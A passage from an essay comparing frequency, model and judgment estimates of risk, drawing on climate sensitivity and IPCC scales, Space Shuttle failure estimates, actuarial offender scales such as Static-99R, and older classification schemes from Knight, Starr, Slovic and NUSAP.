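p(S | E₁, E₂, E₃) ∝ p(E₁ | S) × p(E₂ | S) × p(E₃ | S) × p(S)

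S is the climate sensitivity, and E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the three lines of evidence. Each of the first three terms on the right is the probability of seeing that evidence if the sensitivity were S, and p(S) is the prior. A value of S gets a high probability only if it fits all three lines. As with the two diesel generators at a nuclear plant, multiplying is correct only if errors in the three lines are independent, so the team also examined how much shared errors could affect the result.

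They had to choose a prior too, and there is more than one way to be neutral. Climate sensitivity depends on two quantities:

S = F / λ

F is the extra heat the Earth retains when carbon dioxide doubles, about 4 watts per square meter. λ is the extra heat it loses to space for each degree of warming. If λ is 1.3, the sensitivity is about 3.1°C.

Suppose an analyst knows only that S lies between 1°C and 10°C. If she treats all these values as equally likely, her prior probability that S exceeds 5°C is 56%. If she instead treats all values of λ from 0.4 to 4 as equally likely, that probability is 11%. Both priors seem to express ignorance, and she can't use temperature records to decide which one to start with.

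Sherwood's team used a prior of the second type for its main calculation, with equal probability across the strengths of the separate processes that make up λ. This gave a two-thirds chance that the sensitivity lies between 2.6°C and 3.9°C. Making all values of S equally likely instead moved the range to about 2.8°C to 4.5°C. The upper end rose by about 0.6°C, much less than the gap between 11% and 56% might suggest, because the evidence was strong enough to outweigh most of the difference between the priors. The team reported this alternative alongside its main result and found that its two-thirds range stayed within 2.3°C to 4.5°C under all its tests.

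### The IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales

In its 2021 report the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, with a "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C. It drew on the work of Sherwood's team, but reassessed each line of evidence with newer studies and added another, based on the relation across many climate models between something scientists can observe today and the warming each model predicts. The combined range it settled on was slightly wider than the one Sherwood's team had calculated, and its limits were rounder numbers.

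The IPCC also stopped counting the sensitivities of climate models as a separate line of evidence. The newest models gave values from 1.8°C to 5.6°C, and some of those with the highest values had simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers had recorded. The IPCC thus gave less weight to a model estimate than the Charney panel had. It still used models to interpret the other evidence, so it was discounting these particular results because they fitted the observations less well, rather than rejecting models as a kind of source.

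The likelihood scale in IPCC reports gives words such as "likely" fixed meanings. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) lists four terms from the 2013 report: "virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, "extremely likely" at least 95%, "very likely" at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%.

The IPCC has a second scale, for confidence, which runs from very low to very high. Under a 2010 guidance note, authors choose a level based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far the evidence and the experts agree. Confidence is not a probability. Somebody might give a 50% chance of heads for a coin she has tossed a thousand times, and also a 50% chance that a stranger's horse will win a two-horse race, but she should have much more confidence in the first number.

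Likelihood and confidence have separate labels, but these labels do not distinguish frequency, model and judgment estimates. The guidance note allows authors to derive a likelihood from statistics, models or expert elicitation, so a reader who sees "likely" has to look in the chapter to find out which they used. The confidence scale adds the authors' opinion of how well those sources, of whatever kind, support the number.

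### Ice-sheet collapse and the main sea-level range

The IPCC went further in its 2021 sea level projections, leaving out of its main range some ways in which the Antarctic ice sheet might break up unusually fast. For a scenario with very high emissions, that range was a rise of 0.63 to 1.01 meters by 2100, relative to the average for 1995 to 2014. The IPCC called this range likely and gave it medium confidence. In one of the excluded processes, floating ice that holds back the glaciers disappears and leaves ice cliffs so tall that they collapse under their own weight. Scientists disagreed about whether this would happen and how quickly.

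The IPCC showed a second projection that included such processes and labeled it low confidence. In the same scenario, the upper end of the corresponding range rose from 1.01 meters to about 1.6 meters. In the report's summary for policymakers, the IPCC warned that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 meters by 2100.

Part of this second projection came from an expert elicitation that Jonathan Bamber and his colleagues published in 2019. They asked 22 ice-sheet specialists how much melting ice would add to sea levels, and gave more weight to those who had done better on test questions with known answers. RMS had not tested skill this way when it averaged its four hurricane scientists. For a world about 5°C warmer, the specialists' combined median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 51 centimeters by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimeters.

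The IPCC kept an expert elicitation outside its main range for sea-level rise, which looks like the separate treatment that Narayanan and Kapoor want for judgment estimates. But the low-confidence projection that used the elicitation also used a computer model of Antarctic ice-cliff collapse. The IPCC put the two estimates together because the evidence for both was limited and scientists disagreed about it. Because it published them, an engineer can plan for the main range when building a cheap footpath along the shore and allow for the higher figure when choosing a site for a nuclear plant.

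## Two fields that ranked one source above another: the Space Shuttle and offender assessment

The IPCC kept its ice-cliff projection out of the main range because the evidence for it was weak. When NASA designed the Space Shuttle, it went further and made it a general rule to rely on engineering judgment instead of probability numbers. Psychologists who assess offenders have mostly come to the opposite rule, that a score based on past cases should outrank a professional's opinion. Both rules rank estimates by kind, regardless of how good a particular number is.

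### One in 100 or one in 100,000

On January 28, 1986, the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its two solid-fuel boosters. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ran from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and the managers gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

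Feynman found the same gap when he asked about the Shuttle's main engines. In a talk the next year, he described asking three engineers and a manager to each write down the chance that the engines would make a flight fail (Feynman, 1987). The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, then said under questioning that he was 100 percent confident, minus a tiny amount that he put at 1 in 100,000. Engineers did not always agree with one another, though. The appendix lists an estimate of 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the company that made the engines, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant.

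Feynman made his own estimate of how often a Shuttle engine would fail. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, and a mission took about 500 seconds, so the count gives one failure per 31 engine flights. Only three of the failures came in the second half of that running time, and counting that half alone gives 1 in 83. Because engineers had probably fixed many of the faults, he guessed that at least one new surprise would turn up in the next 250,000 seconds, or 1 in 500. This judgment cut the counted rate about sixfold, although he meant 1 in 500 as a minimum and left out known faults that nobody had yet solved.

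### How the count of failed rockets shrank

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the Shuttle should carry explosive charges that would let controllers destroy it if it was falling toward a city. He studied the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25.

The appendix then lowers this figure to perhaps 1 in 50 for a mature rocket, because many of the failures happened on a rocket's first few flights, when engineers were still finding design errors. With special care in choosing and inspecting parts, the rate might fall below 1 in 100, though 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Ullian settled on about 1 in 100, which he thought high enough to justify the charges. Feynman added that a Shuttle has two boosters, so the risk per flight is double the risk per rocket.

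Only the 1 in 25 is a frequency estimate. Someone had to judge how many failures to excuse as early errors and how much the extra care was worth, and the appendix gives no calculation for either. Excusing the early errors was also questionable for a vehicle that had flown only a few times. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett examined 19 launch systems and found that about 28% of their first few launches failed to reach orbit, against a long-run average of 7%. These figures cover whole rockets, not just boosters, but they suggest that the early record was a better reference class for the Shuttle than the mature one.

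A committee had already made a much larger reduction. NASA planned to use a Shuttle to launch Galileo, a probe with a plutonium power source, and federal rules required it to estimate the risk of an accident. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes the first such study, which the J. H. Wiggins Company published between 1979 and 1982. Between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 past solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically. The committee overseeing the study assumed a rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, because the records included motors developed 10 to 20 years earlier. It then added a second figure of 1 in 10,000 to reflect improvements made for carrying astronauts.

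The Wiggins report labeled both figures as the committee's decisions, so it met the test of labeling each kind of estimate separately. This allowed others to object to the figures, and in 1983 analysts at Teledyne Energy Systems criticized the "arbitrary assignment of risk levels" and concluded from similar records that a booster would fail about once in 100 flights.

NASA's own 1985 analysis gave an estimate another ten times lower. It assigned each type of failure a level from a table, and the level for a fracture in a booster's case or joints was equated with 1 in 100,000. Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a House committee that the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000 "and that is our design objective", so NASA was using its target as its estimate. When asked where the number came from, he said NASA had used engineering judgment in reviewing the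 design because it didn't feel it had a statistical database.

### Why NASA put judgment first

According to Haggai Cohen, then NASA's deputy chief engineer, the agency had hired General Electric during the Apollo program to calculate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely. The answer was less than 5%. NASA's administrator feared that the number could do "irreparable harm" if the public heard it, and ended the work.

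The Apollo record gives some reason to distrust that result. Crews set out to land on the Moon seven times, and six landed and came home. If the chance of success had been 5% each time, the probability of at least six successes would have been about 1 in 10 million. The comparison is a little unfair to General Electric, because engineers improved the spacecraft after the estimate. But Cohen's account suggests that NASA dropped the method because the number was embarrassing, before anyone could know it was wrong.

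NASA listed the ways each Shuttle part could fail and ranked them by how bad the worst result would be. A part was in the top category if its failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle. The ranking showed which failures would be worst, but not how likely any part was to fail. In the 1985 analysis, NASA's staff explained that they had decided early in the program not to use probability numbers in the design because verifying them would take an impractical amount of testing and standard failure rates had proved too pessimistic for crewed flight.

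Those reasons concern the quality of evidence, and a regulator could accept them for a particular valve. NASA applied them to the whole program before most of the evidence existed, and the policy then stopped the evidence from accumulating. NASA did not fit clocks to record how long components had been running, and when it wanted statistics after 1986, it had not collected them.

NASA also needed money for the Shuttle. The project had little political support in the early 1970s, and NASA had to persuade the White House and Congress that the Shuttle would be cheap and routine. A retired NASA director told IEEE Spectrum that some people at the agency "began to confuse desire with reality".

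Feynman mainly objected that NASA applied its rule inconsistently. Its officials refused to estimate reliability from the record of past rockets, but defended that refusal by citing past success in crewed flight. They also took each flight that survived damaged O-rings as evidence that the next one was safe. In one case hot gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and they called this a safety factor of three, although the rings were not supposed to erode at all. NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some of the measurements were twice the fitted value.

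Preferring judgment also did not settle whose judgment to use. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 were both judgments about the Shuttle, and NASA had given up the records that could have helped it choose between them.

### What NASA found when it calculated the risk

After the accident, NASA began calculating the risk of Shuttle flights again. A study it commissioned for the delayed Galileo launch, completed in December 1988, put the chance of losing a Shuttle between launch and the release of its payload at 1 in 78, give or take a factor of two. NASA's own analyses gave 1 in 131 in 1995 and 1 in 234 in 1998, but both covered only part of the risk. In 2003 a second Shuttle, Columbia, broke up as it returned to Earth because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch.

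Hamlin, Canga and colleagues described the most complete version of the Shuttle assessment in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*. They built it from fault trees and event trees, as reactor engineers do, and almost 200 people contributed. To estimate how often a crew would make a fatal error while landing, for example, they took values from a general method for predicting human error and revised them by Bayes' rule, using data from real landings and simulators. They also used engineering judgment where they had to make assumptions. NASA had stopped ranking counts and judgment one above the other and now combined them in the same estimates, as reactor engineers do.

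They estimated a 1 in 85 chance of losing the vehicle and crew, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. They noted that this agreed well with the record at the time, two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they built the model after both accidents and knew what had caused them. The largest risk in the model, at 31% of the total, was a strike by a tiny meteoroid or orbiting debris, which had never destroyed a Shuttle.

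NASA's analysts also applied the model to earlier flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after each accident had exposed its cause. The estimated chance of disaster on the first flight, in 1981, was about 1 in 12. If that is right, the engineers' 1 in 100 was also far too optimistic for the early Shuttle, and Ullian's raw count, doubled for two boosters, was closer than any of the adjusted figures. The match is partly a coincidence, because the later estimate covers other dangers, such as falling foam, as well as the boosters. The estimate may also be too high, since at 1 in 12 per flight NASA would have had only about a 12% chance of flying the 24 missions before Challenger's last flight without a loss.

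Harry Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, argues that NASA accepted a dangerous design because it had stopped analyzing risk. To check how much an analysis would have helped, we can use work by Benjamin and his co-authors, one of whom recalculated the early risks as if neither the Challenger nor the Columbia accident had happened. The true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed study would have shown at the time. Engineers knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could hit the vehicle, but they underestimated both risks. An analysis would have missed most of the danger, but its estimate would still have been more than a thousand times higher than 1 in 100,000.

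The Shuttle made 135 flights before it retired in 2011, and two ended with the loss of the orbiter and its crew. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 on each flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The two losses therefore rule out the managers' figure, but 135 flights are too few to distinguish a risk of 1 in 60 from 1 in 100.

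### How psychologists score an offender

Judges, parole boards and prison officials need to know how likely a person is to offend again. Far more people leave prison each year than have ever flown on a Shuttle, and researchers can follow them to see who reoffends.

Assessors divide their methods into three groups. With unstructured clinical judgment, a psychologist or psychiatrist reads the file, interviews the person and reaches an opinion in whatever way seems best. An actuarial scale assigns points to a fixed list of items and uses a table to convert the total into the reoffending rate of earlier groups with similar totals. With structured professional judgment, the assessor works through a set list of risk factors but decides how much each one matters in the case, and usually concludes that the risk is low, moderate or high without giving a percentage. This division has no category for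 model estimates, since none of the methods calculates risk from a theory of why people offend.

Static-99R is a widely used actuarial scale for men convicted of sexual offences. It has ten items:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age at release | 1 if under 35; 0 if 35 to 39; −1 if 40 to 59; −3 if 60 or older |
| Has never lived with a partner for two years | 1 |
| Conviction for non-sexual violence at the same time as the current sexual offence | 1 |
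| Earlier conviction for non-sexual violence | 1 |
| Earlier charges or convictions for sexual offences | 0 to 3, depending on the number |
| Four or more earlier sentencing dates | 1 |
| Any conviction for a sexual offence without contact, such as exposure | 1 |
| Any victim outside the family | 1 |
| Any victim who was a stranger | 1 |
| Any male victim | 1 |

Total scores range from −3 to 12. Suppose a man leaves prison at 30, has never lived with a partner for two years, has one earlier conviction for a sexual offence, and had a female victim who was an acquaintance. He gets one point for each of these facts except the victim's sex, so his score is 4. In the scale developers' 2016 tables, about 11% of men with that score in ordinary samples faced a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence within five years. If he were 41 at release, his score would be 2 and the rate a little under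 6%.

The percentages are not raw counts, because few men have the highest scores. The developers smoothed them with a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × score

Here p is the reoffending rate, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. In the ordinary samples, each extra point multiplies the odds of reoffending, p / (1 − p), by a little over 1.4. The curve adds a small modeling assumption to what is otherwise a frequency estimate.

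### Formulas against clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the comparison in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly he chose them, that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical rule. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better.

Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly outperformed the professionals in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the professionals clearly won in 6% to 16% and the two did about equally well in the rest. Experience did not eliminate the rules' advantage, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. Most of these predictions did not concern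 crime. The average advantage was modest, but using a rule also usually costs less than consulting a psychiatrist.

Both reviews compared ways of combining information. A rule can use a clinician's opinion, such as a rating of how hostile a patient seems, and still count as mechanical if it always gives that rating the same weight. Meehl's evidence is therefore a reason to distrust professionals when they weigh the facts in their heads, but not to discard everything they notice.

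*The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2009), which covers 118 samples, compared all three methods. Accuracy can be measured as the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender was rated a higher risk than a randomly chosen man who did not reoffend, with guessing at 50%. The paper's results correspond to about 68% for actuarial scales designed for sexual reoffending, 63% for structured judgment and 62% for unstructured judgment, though the structured judgment figure rests on only a handful of studies. A later review of one actuarial scale, Static-99R, found about 70% (Helmus and colleagues, 2022), which means nearly a third of such pairs were ranked in the wrong order.

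More recent evidence supports the ranking. Viljoen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 studies that directly compared structured tools with unstructured judgment, and found that the tools better predicted violent, sexual and general reoffending. Courts have been slower to accept the ranking. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the US Supreme Court allowed psychiatrists to testify that a defendant would be dangerous, although the American Psychiatric Association had told it that such long-term predictions were wrong about two times out of three.

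### When professionals override the score

Meehl thought that a clinician should sometimes overrule a formula. He imagined an equation that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. If the professor has just broken his leg, anyone sensible will ignore the equation, even though its author never collected data on broken legs. But professionals may treat too many cases as exceptions of this kind.

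Studies suggest that predictions become less accurate when assessors override an actuarial score. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found three studies in which assessors could adjust the score, and in all three the adjusted ratings predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) examined offenders in Ontario whose assessors could change the category given by a general risk scale. The assessors did so more often for sexual offenders, mostly to raise the category, and the changes made the predictions less accurate.

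A weakness of this evidence is that raising a man's risk category may itself stop him from reoffending, because he may get closer supervision or more treatment. The override would then look like a mistake even though he would have reoffended without it. Studies that follow people after release can't easily distinguish these overrides from ones that were wrong, although supervision is unlikely to be effective enough to account for all of the loss in accuracy.

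### The judgments inside an actuarial scale

Karl Hanson and David Thornton used judgment to choose the ten items in the original Static-99. They combined two earlier scales and favored facts that an official could find in a criminal record. A man's attitude toward his victims might also predict what he does, but it is harder to score consistently. The developers changed the points for age in the revised version because older men had reoffended less than the original scale implied.

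Researchers also had to decide what to count as reoffending. They could count new charges or only new convictions, over five years or twenty, but they could not count offences that nobody reported. If the police charged only one in three of the men who reoffended, an observed rate of 11% would mean a true rate of 33%.

The final percentage depends most on the choice of comparison sample. Helmus and colleagues (2012) examined 23 samples and found that men with higher scores reoffended more in all kinds of groups, but that the rate for a given score differed substantially across samples. The developers therefore published one table for ordinary samples from whole prison or probation systems and another for men whom officials had singled out as high-risk, for instance by sending them to intensive treatment. For a score of 4, the five-year reoffending rate is about 11% in the first table and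 17% in the second.

The developers advise assessors to use the ordinary table unless they have a strong reason not to, but assessors cannot tell from the score alone whether a man belongs with the high-risk group. An insurer faces the same problem when choosing a reference class for a young driver, but the consequences are more serious for an offender. Some American states can detain a man after his sentence ends if a court finds him likely to reoffend, and two experts at such a hearing can score him identically on every item yet give different percentages because they chose different tables.

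### The case for structured judgment

Defenders of structured judgment argue that officials often need something other than a percentage. A probation officer has to decide what to do about a man's drinking or his access to children, and almost nothing the man does after release can lower his Static-99R score. A structured assessment identifies the problems that treatment might change and the situations in which he would be most dangerous. It can also include something rare that no scale covers, such as a specific threat against a named person.

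Structured judgment may be more accurate than the figures for sexual offenders suggest. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2011) compared nine tools across 68 studies, and the most accurate was the SAVRY, a structured-judgment guide for violence by adolescents. Two well-known scored instruments were the least accurate. The tools had been used on different populations, so the differences in accuracy may not be due to method alone, but the comparison shows that structured judgment can perform well.

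Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) made a more basic objection, that very little can be inferred about one man from the rate for his group. They calculated margins of error for individuals wide enough to make an actuarial percentage nearly useless. Other statisticians replied that the calculation made no sense, since a single man either reoffends or doesn't, and no interval around 11% can describe that. Their reply seems right. If group rates could not inform decisions about individuals, clinical experience would be open to the same objection, because it also comes from other people's cases.

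Some assessors now combine the methods by rule. They rate changeable traits such as impulsiveness on a second scale, STABLE-2007, and use a fixed table to merge that rating with the Static-99R score. Assessors use judgment when they rate the traits, but the table determines how much the rating counts.

### Why this ranking could be tested

Psychologists could rank their methods because they had thousands of cases with known outcomes and could apply two methods to the same people. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 released men, of whom 100 reoffend. Luck would typically shift a method's measured accuracy by only about three percentage points, on the scale where guessing scores 50%. One study of that size might leave some doubt about the gap between 68% and 62%, but a few more would settle it. Until the Challenger accident, NASA had only 24 Shuttle flights, all successful, to compare with anyone's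 estimate.

Even the psychologists' record is incomplete. If a court detains a man because an expert considers him dangerous, he cannot reoffend in the community, so nobody finds out whether the expert was right.

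## Earlier classifications of risk estimates

Psychologists ranked their methods to find out which best predicted reoffending. Since at least 1921, other writers had been sorting probabilities by source, but hardly any did so to decide which numbers a government may act on. Their categories often resemble the three in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, even where the purpose was quite different.

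### Knight's three types of probability

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. He argued that if everyone could foresee costs and prices, competition would remove any gap between them. A known rate of loss does not create a gap either, because a business can treat it as a cost. Champagne makers, for example, lose a steady share of their bottles to bursting and add the loss to the price. The owner of one building can't do this with fire, but an insurer can do it for thousands of owners. Knight therefore had to separate the probabilities that people can pool in this way from those that they can't.

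Knight distinguished three types of probability. People calculate an a priori probability from equally likely cases, as with a perfect die. He wrote that it would be "merely ridiculous" to throw such a die a few hundred thousand times to learn how often it lands on a six. People get a statistical probability by counting, as insurers do with fires, and Knight thought it just as ridiculous to calculate from first principles what share of a region's buildings will burn. He used "estimates" for cases with "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory, a decision with too few close precedents to count.

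In the next chapter Knight called the two measurable types "risk" and the unmeasurable one "uncertainty". He also used the terms "objective" and "subjective" probability for risk and uncertainty. In his theory, profit comes from uncertainty.

Knight's dice differ from a scientific model because anyone can get one in six from the symmetry of a die, whereas a reactor engineer needs failure rates for pumps and generators, and an astronomer needs sightings of asteroids. Knight had no separate type for a calculation that combines a theory with measured quantities. Sherlock Holmes's six busts, which Narayanan and Kapoor use to illustrate a model estimate, would not clearly qualify as a priori either. Knight held that we call a coin fair because we know that nothing favors heads, not merely because we know of nothing that does. Holmes merely knows of nothing that favors one bust over another. According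 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only clear-cut cases of known probabilities seem to be textbook devices such as dice and coins that we suppose to be fair.

Knight thought insurers combined counts with judgment. He described how they sort buildings into groups as finely as they can, then adjust the rate within a group for special circumstances that are "practically always present". They make these adjustments partly by judgment, since an insurer can tell with some accuracy whether a building is more dangerous than the rest of its group, and by how much. Even with a good count, anyone who is confident that past proportions will continue must also believe that the causes left out of the classification are random, and Knight regarded that belief as an a priori judgment.

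He therefore expected to find "all gradations" between a uniform group of fire risks and a completely unique decision, and thought that neither extreme occurs in practice. He wrote that the difference between a statistical probability and an estimate was "a matter of degree only". Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own spectrum, from coin tosses to extinction caused by AI, in nearly the same words.

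Knight also called it meaningless and misleading to speak of an objective probability that a judgment is correct. He still thought business would be impossible without judgment estimates. The manufacturer might look up how often other factories had expanded successfully, but Knight was certain that the man would give far more weight to his own view of how good his judgment was. Other people can check that view by recording how his past decisions turned out, which brings confidence in his judgment closer to a statistical probability. Psychologists later did much the same when they compared clinicians' predictions with the records of released offenders.

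Knight thought a person could combine the objective and subjective kinds of estimate in a single decision. Suppose a merchant believes that 80% of ships on a route arrive on time and is 90% sure of that figure. On Knight's account, the merchant multiplies the two and is 72% confident that a ship will arrive on time. The product leaves out the chance that a ship arrives on time even though his figure is wrong, so it is better as a description of how confident he feels than as a calculation. The IPCC later put the two judgments on separate scales, one for likelihood and one for confidence.

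### Real, statistical, predicted and perceived risk

In 1976 Chauncey Starr, Richard Rudman and Chris Whipple, of the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute, described four kinds of risk. Real risk is the level of danger that future events will reveal. Statistical risk comes from existing accident data, while predicted risk comes from models based on historical studies. Perceived risk is what individuals sense intuitively.

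The real risk of flying on a new type of airliner depends on flights that nobody has made yet. An insurer can estimate a statistical risk from the crashes of earlier airliners, and an engineer can calculate a predicted risk from the new airliner's design and the failure rates of its parts. A passenger's own sense of the danger is the perceived risk.

Real risk in this sense is not an estimate, because nobody can know it in advance. The other three kinds seem to match the frequency, model and judgment estimates of 2024, but perceived risk is mainly the intuition of ordinary people. None of the four covers the trained judgment of a specialist, such as a Shuttle engineer or a member of the pipe-break panel. An analyst using them would probably count such opinions as statistical or predicted risk, where a reader is unlikely to notice them.

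The contrast with perceived risk had a practical purpose in the 1970s, when the nuclear industry faced public opposition that its engineers thought out of proportion to the danger. Cross, in *The Risk of Reliance on Perceived Risk*, credits Starr and others with alerting society in that decade to the public's inaccurate perceptions. Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, describes Starr and Whipple as believing that experts calculate probabilities in a completely objective and value-free way. She criticizes that view, but if her description is fair, they ranked data and models above intuition. They were ranking experts above the public, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor apply their objection to the experts themselves.

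### Judgment inside the experts' calculations

Several psychologists objected that experts' calculations also depend on intuition. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) argued that even plentiful statistics, such as those on car accidents, have to be interpreted and judged for relevance. For newer dangers such as nuclear power, analysts use fault trees and rely on "educated intuition" to decide how to structure the problem, which consequences to include and how much each branch matters.

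They supported this with an experiment on a fault tree for a car that won't start. One group of students saw six main causes, such as battery and fuel problems, plus an "other" category, to which they assigned 7.8% of failures. Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. If these students had noticed what was missing, they would have put 46.8% under "other". Instead, they only doubled the first group's 7.8% and assigned most of the failures from the missing branches to the branches they could see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly.

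The result matters for model estimates because missing branches affect the estimated probability. In a further study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Rasmussen's team had the same difficulty with reactors.

Slovic and colleagues also collected evidence that experts are too sure of their judgments. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges contained it. The chance of this would have been 1 in 128 if the ranges had been as reliable as intended and the engineers' errors had been independent. The engineers had similar training and were judging the same embankment, so their errors were probably not independent, and the study is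 weaker evidence than that figure suggests. Slovic and colleagues added that the Reactor Safety Study had set its error ranges using a procedure that psychologists knew to produce overconfidence.

Slovic later went further in *The Risk Game*, writing that judgment enters "every stage of the process" of assessing a risk, and that there is no such thing as real or objective risk, although the dangers are real. His example was American coal mining, where accidental deaths per ton of coal fell a great deal between 1950 and 1970, but deaths per employee rose slightly. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal would probably say mining had become safer, while a union leader would not.

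The coal example supports a narrower claim than Slovic's conclusion. People have to choose between deaths per ton and deaths per worker, and the choice depends on what they care about. Once they have chosen, the rate is a matter of fact, which they can measure well or badly. The fault-tree experiment is better evidence against a clean division between calculation and judgment, because the analysts' intuition changes the answer to a question they have already fixed.

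Shrader-Frechette took a position between Starr's and Slovic's. She argued that "perceived" and "actual" risk are both partly subjective because they involve value judgments, but that science is still objective in several important senses. She advised analysts to emphasize the distinction between perceived and actual risk less and to mediate the ethical conflicts between experts and the public. Slovic also wanted the public to take part in assessing risks, because whoever defines the risk largely determines which solution looks best. Neither of them proposed sorting risk estimates by source and rejecting one kind.

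### A grade for where a number came from

If judgment enters nearly every estimate, an analyst could still show how much. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, philosophers of science whom Slovic cites in support of his view of risk, had developed a notation for doing so, NUSAP, in their 1990 book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*. The name comes from its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three appear in ordinary measurements, such as "5 meters, plus or minus 0.1". The assessment indicates how reliable the number and its spread are. The pedigree is a set of grades for how people produced the number.

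The standard pedigree table for research results has four columns, each with grades from 4 to 0. In the data column, experimental results score 4, historical or field data 3, calculated values 2, educated guesses 1 and uneducated guesses 0. The other columns grade the theory behind the number, how far other scientists accept the result, and how far specialists in the field agree.

In the hypothetical case of the chemical tank in the harbor, the leak rate from old records would get a 3 in the data column, the engineer's figure for the retaining wall a 2, and the panel's allowance for salt air a 1. If the port authority printed those grades beside its final figure, a reader could see that the result depended partly on opinion, which the IPCC's confidence labels do not show.

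NUSAP therefore comes closer than the other schemes to labeling each source separately. Its data column also ranks field records above calculations and calculations above guesses, about three decades before Narayanan and Kapoor did something similar. A guess can still score well in another column if nearly everyone in the field agrees with it, and a count can score badly elsewhere if it has no theory behind it. Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted people to keep using weak numbers, including those with low data grades, with a clear warning attached.

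Assigning the grades also requires judgment, since someone has to decide whether a leak record from an inland plant counts as field data for a harbor. Dutch environmental assessors have used the notation, but it never became standard in insurance or engineering.

### Methods for estimating the risk of human extinction

In a 2013 paper in the journal Risk Analysis, Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel reviewed ways of estimating the probability of human extinction. They mostly compared procedures for turning evidence into a number, and less often compared kinds of evidence. The simplest procedure is a "holistic" assessment, in which a person thinks the matter over and states a probability. In another, the assessor breaks the danger into separate threats and estimates how likely each is to occur and to cause extinction.

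Tonn and Stiefel also considered a method that lets an assessor leave part of a probability unassigned. In an example from Beard and colleagues, evidence about how well humans adapt to environmental change might support a 30% probability that we survive the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability that we do not. The other 60% stays unassigned because that evidence does not settle the question. The assessor does this for each piece of evidence and combines the results with a formula, so a critic can dispute one piece without redoing the whole estimate. In another method, the assessor imagines extinction scenarios until she can think of no more, then judges what share of all possible futures they represent.

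These are all judgment estimates in the terms of the 2024 essay, although some are much easier to check than others. Tonn and Stiefel also proposed giving a panel of experts the results of every method before asking them for a final, holistic assessment. Beard and colleagues thought this might make independent methods too similar and introduce bias.

Beard, Rowe and Fox examined 66 sources that gave a numerical likelihood for a catastrophe, and sorted their methods into four groups. Analytical approaches derive estimates from very general premises. Modeling approaches include projections from past events, fault trees and large computer models. Subjective approaches use the opinions of one person or many, and structured approaches use formal procedures to improve or combine opinions.

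The analytical family does not fit well into the 2024 scheme. Its best-known member is the doomsday argument, which is based on our position in human history. If humans have existed for 200,000 years, and we are equally likely to be living at any point in the whole span of human history, there is a 2.5% chance that we are in its last fortieth. In that case the past is at least 39 times as long as the future, which leaves at most about 5,100 years (200,000 / 39), so the chance of extinction within that time is about 2.5%. Another version gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century. The argument uses no count of past extinctions and no theory of what might kill us. Beard and colleagues rated this family very low on everything except ease of use, but thought it might help people choose a prior where evidence is scarce.

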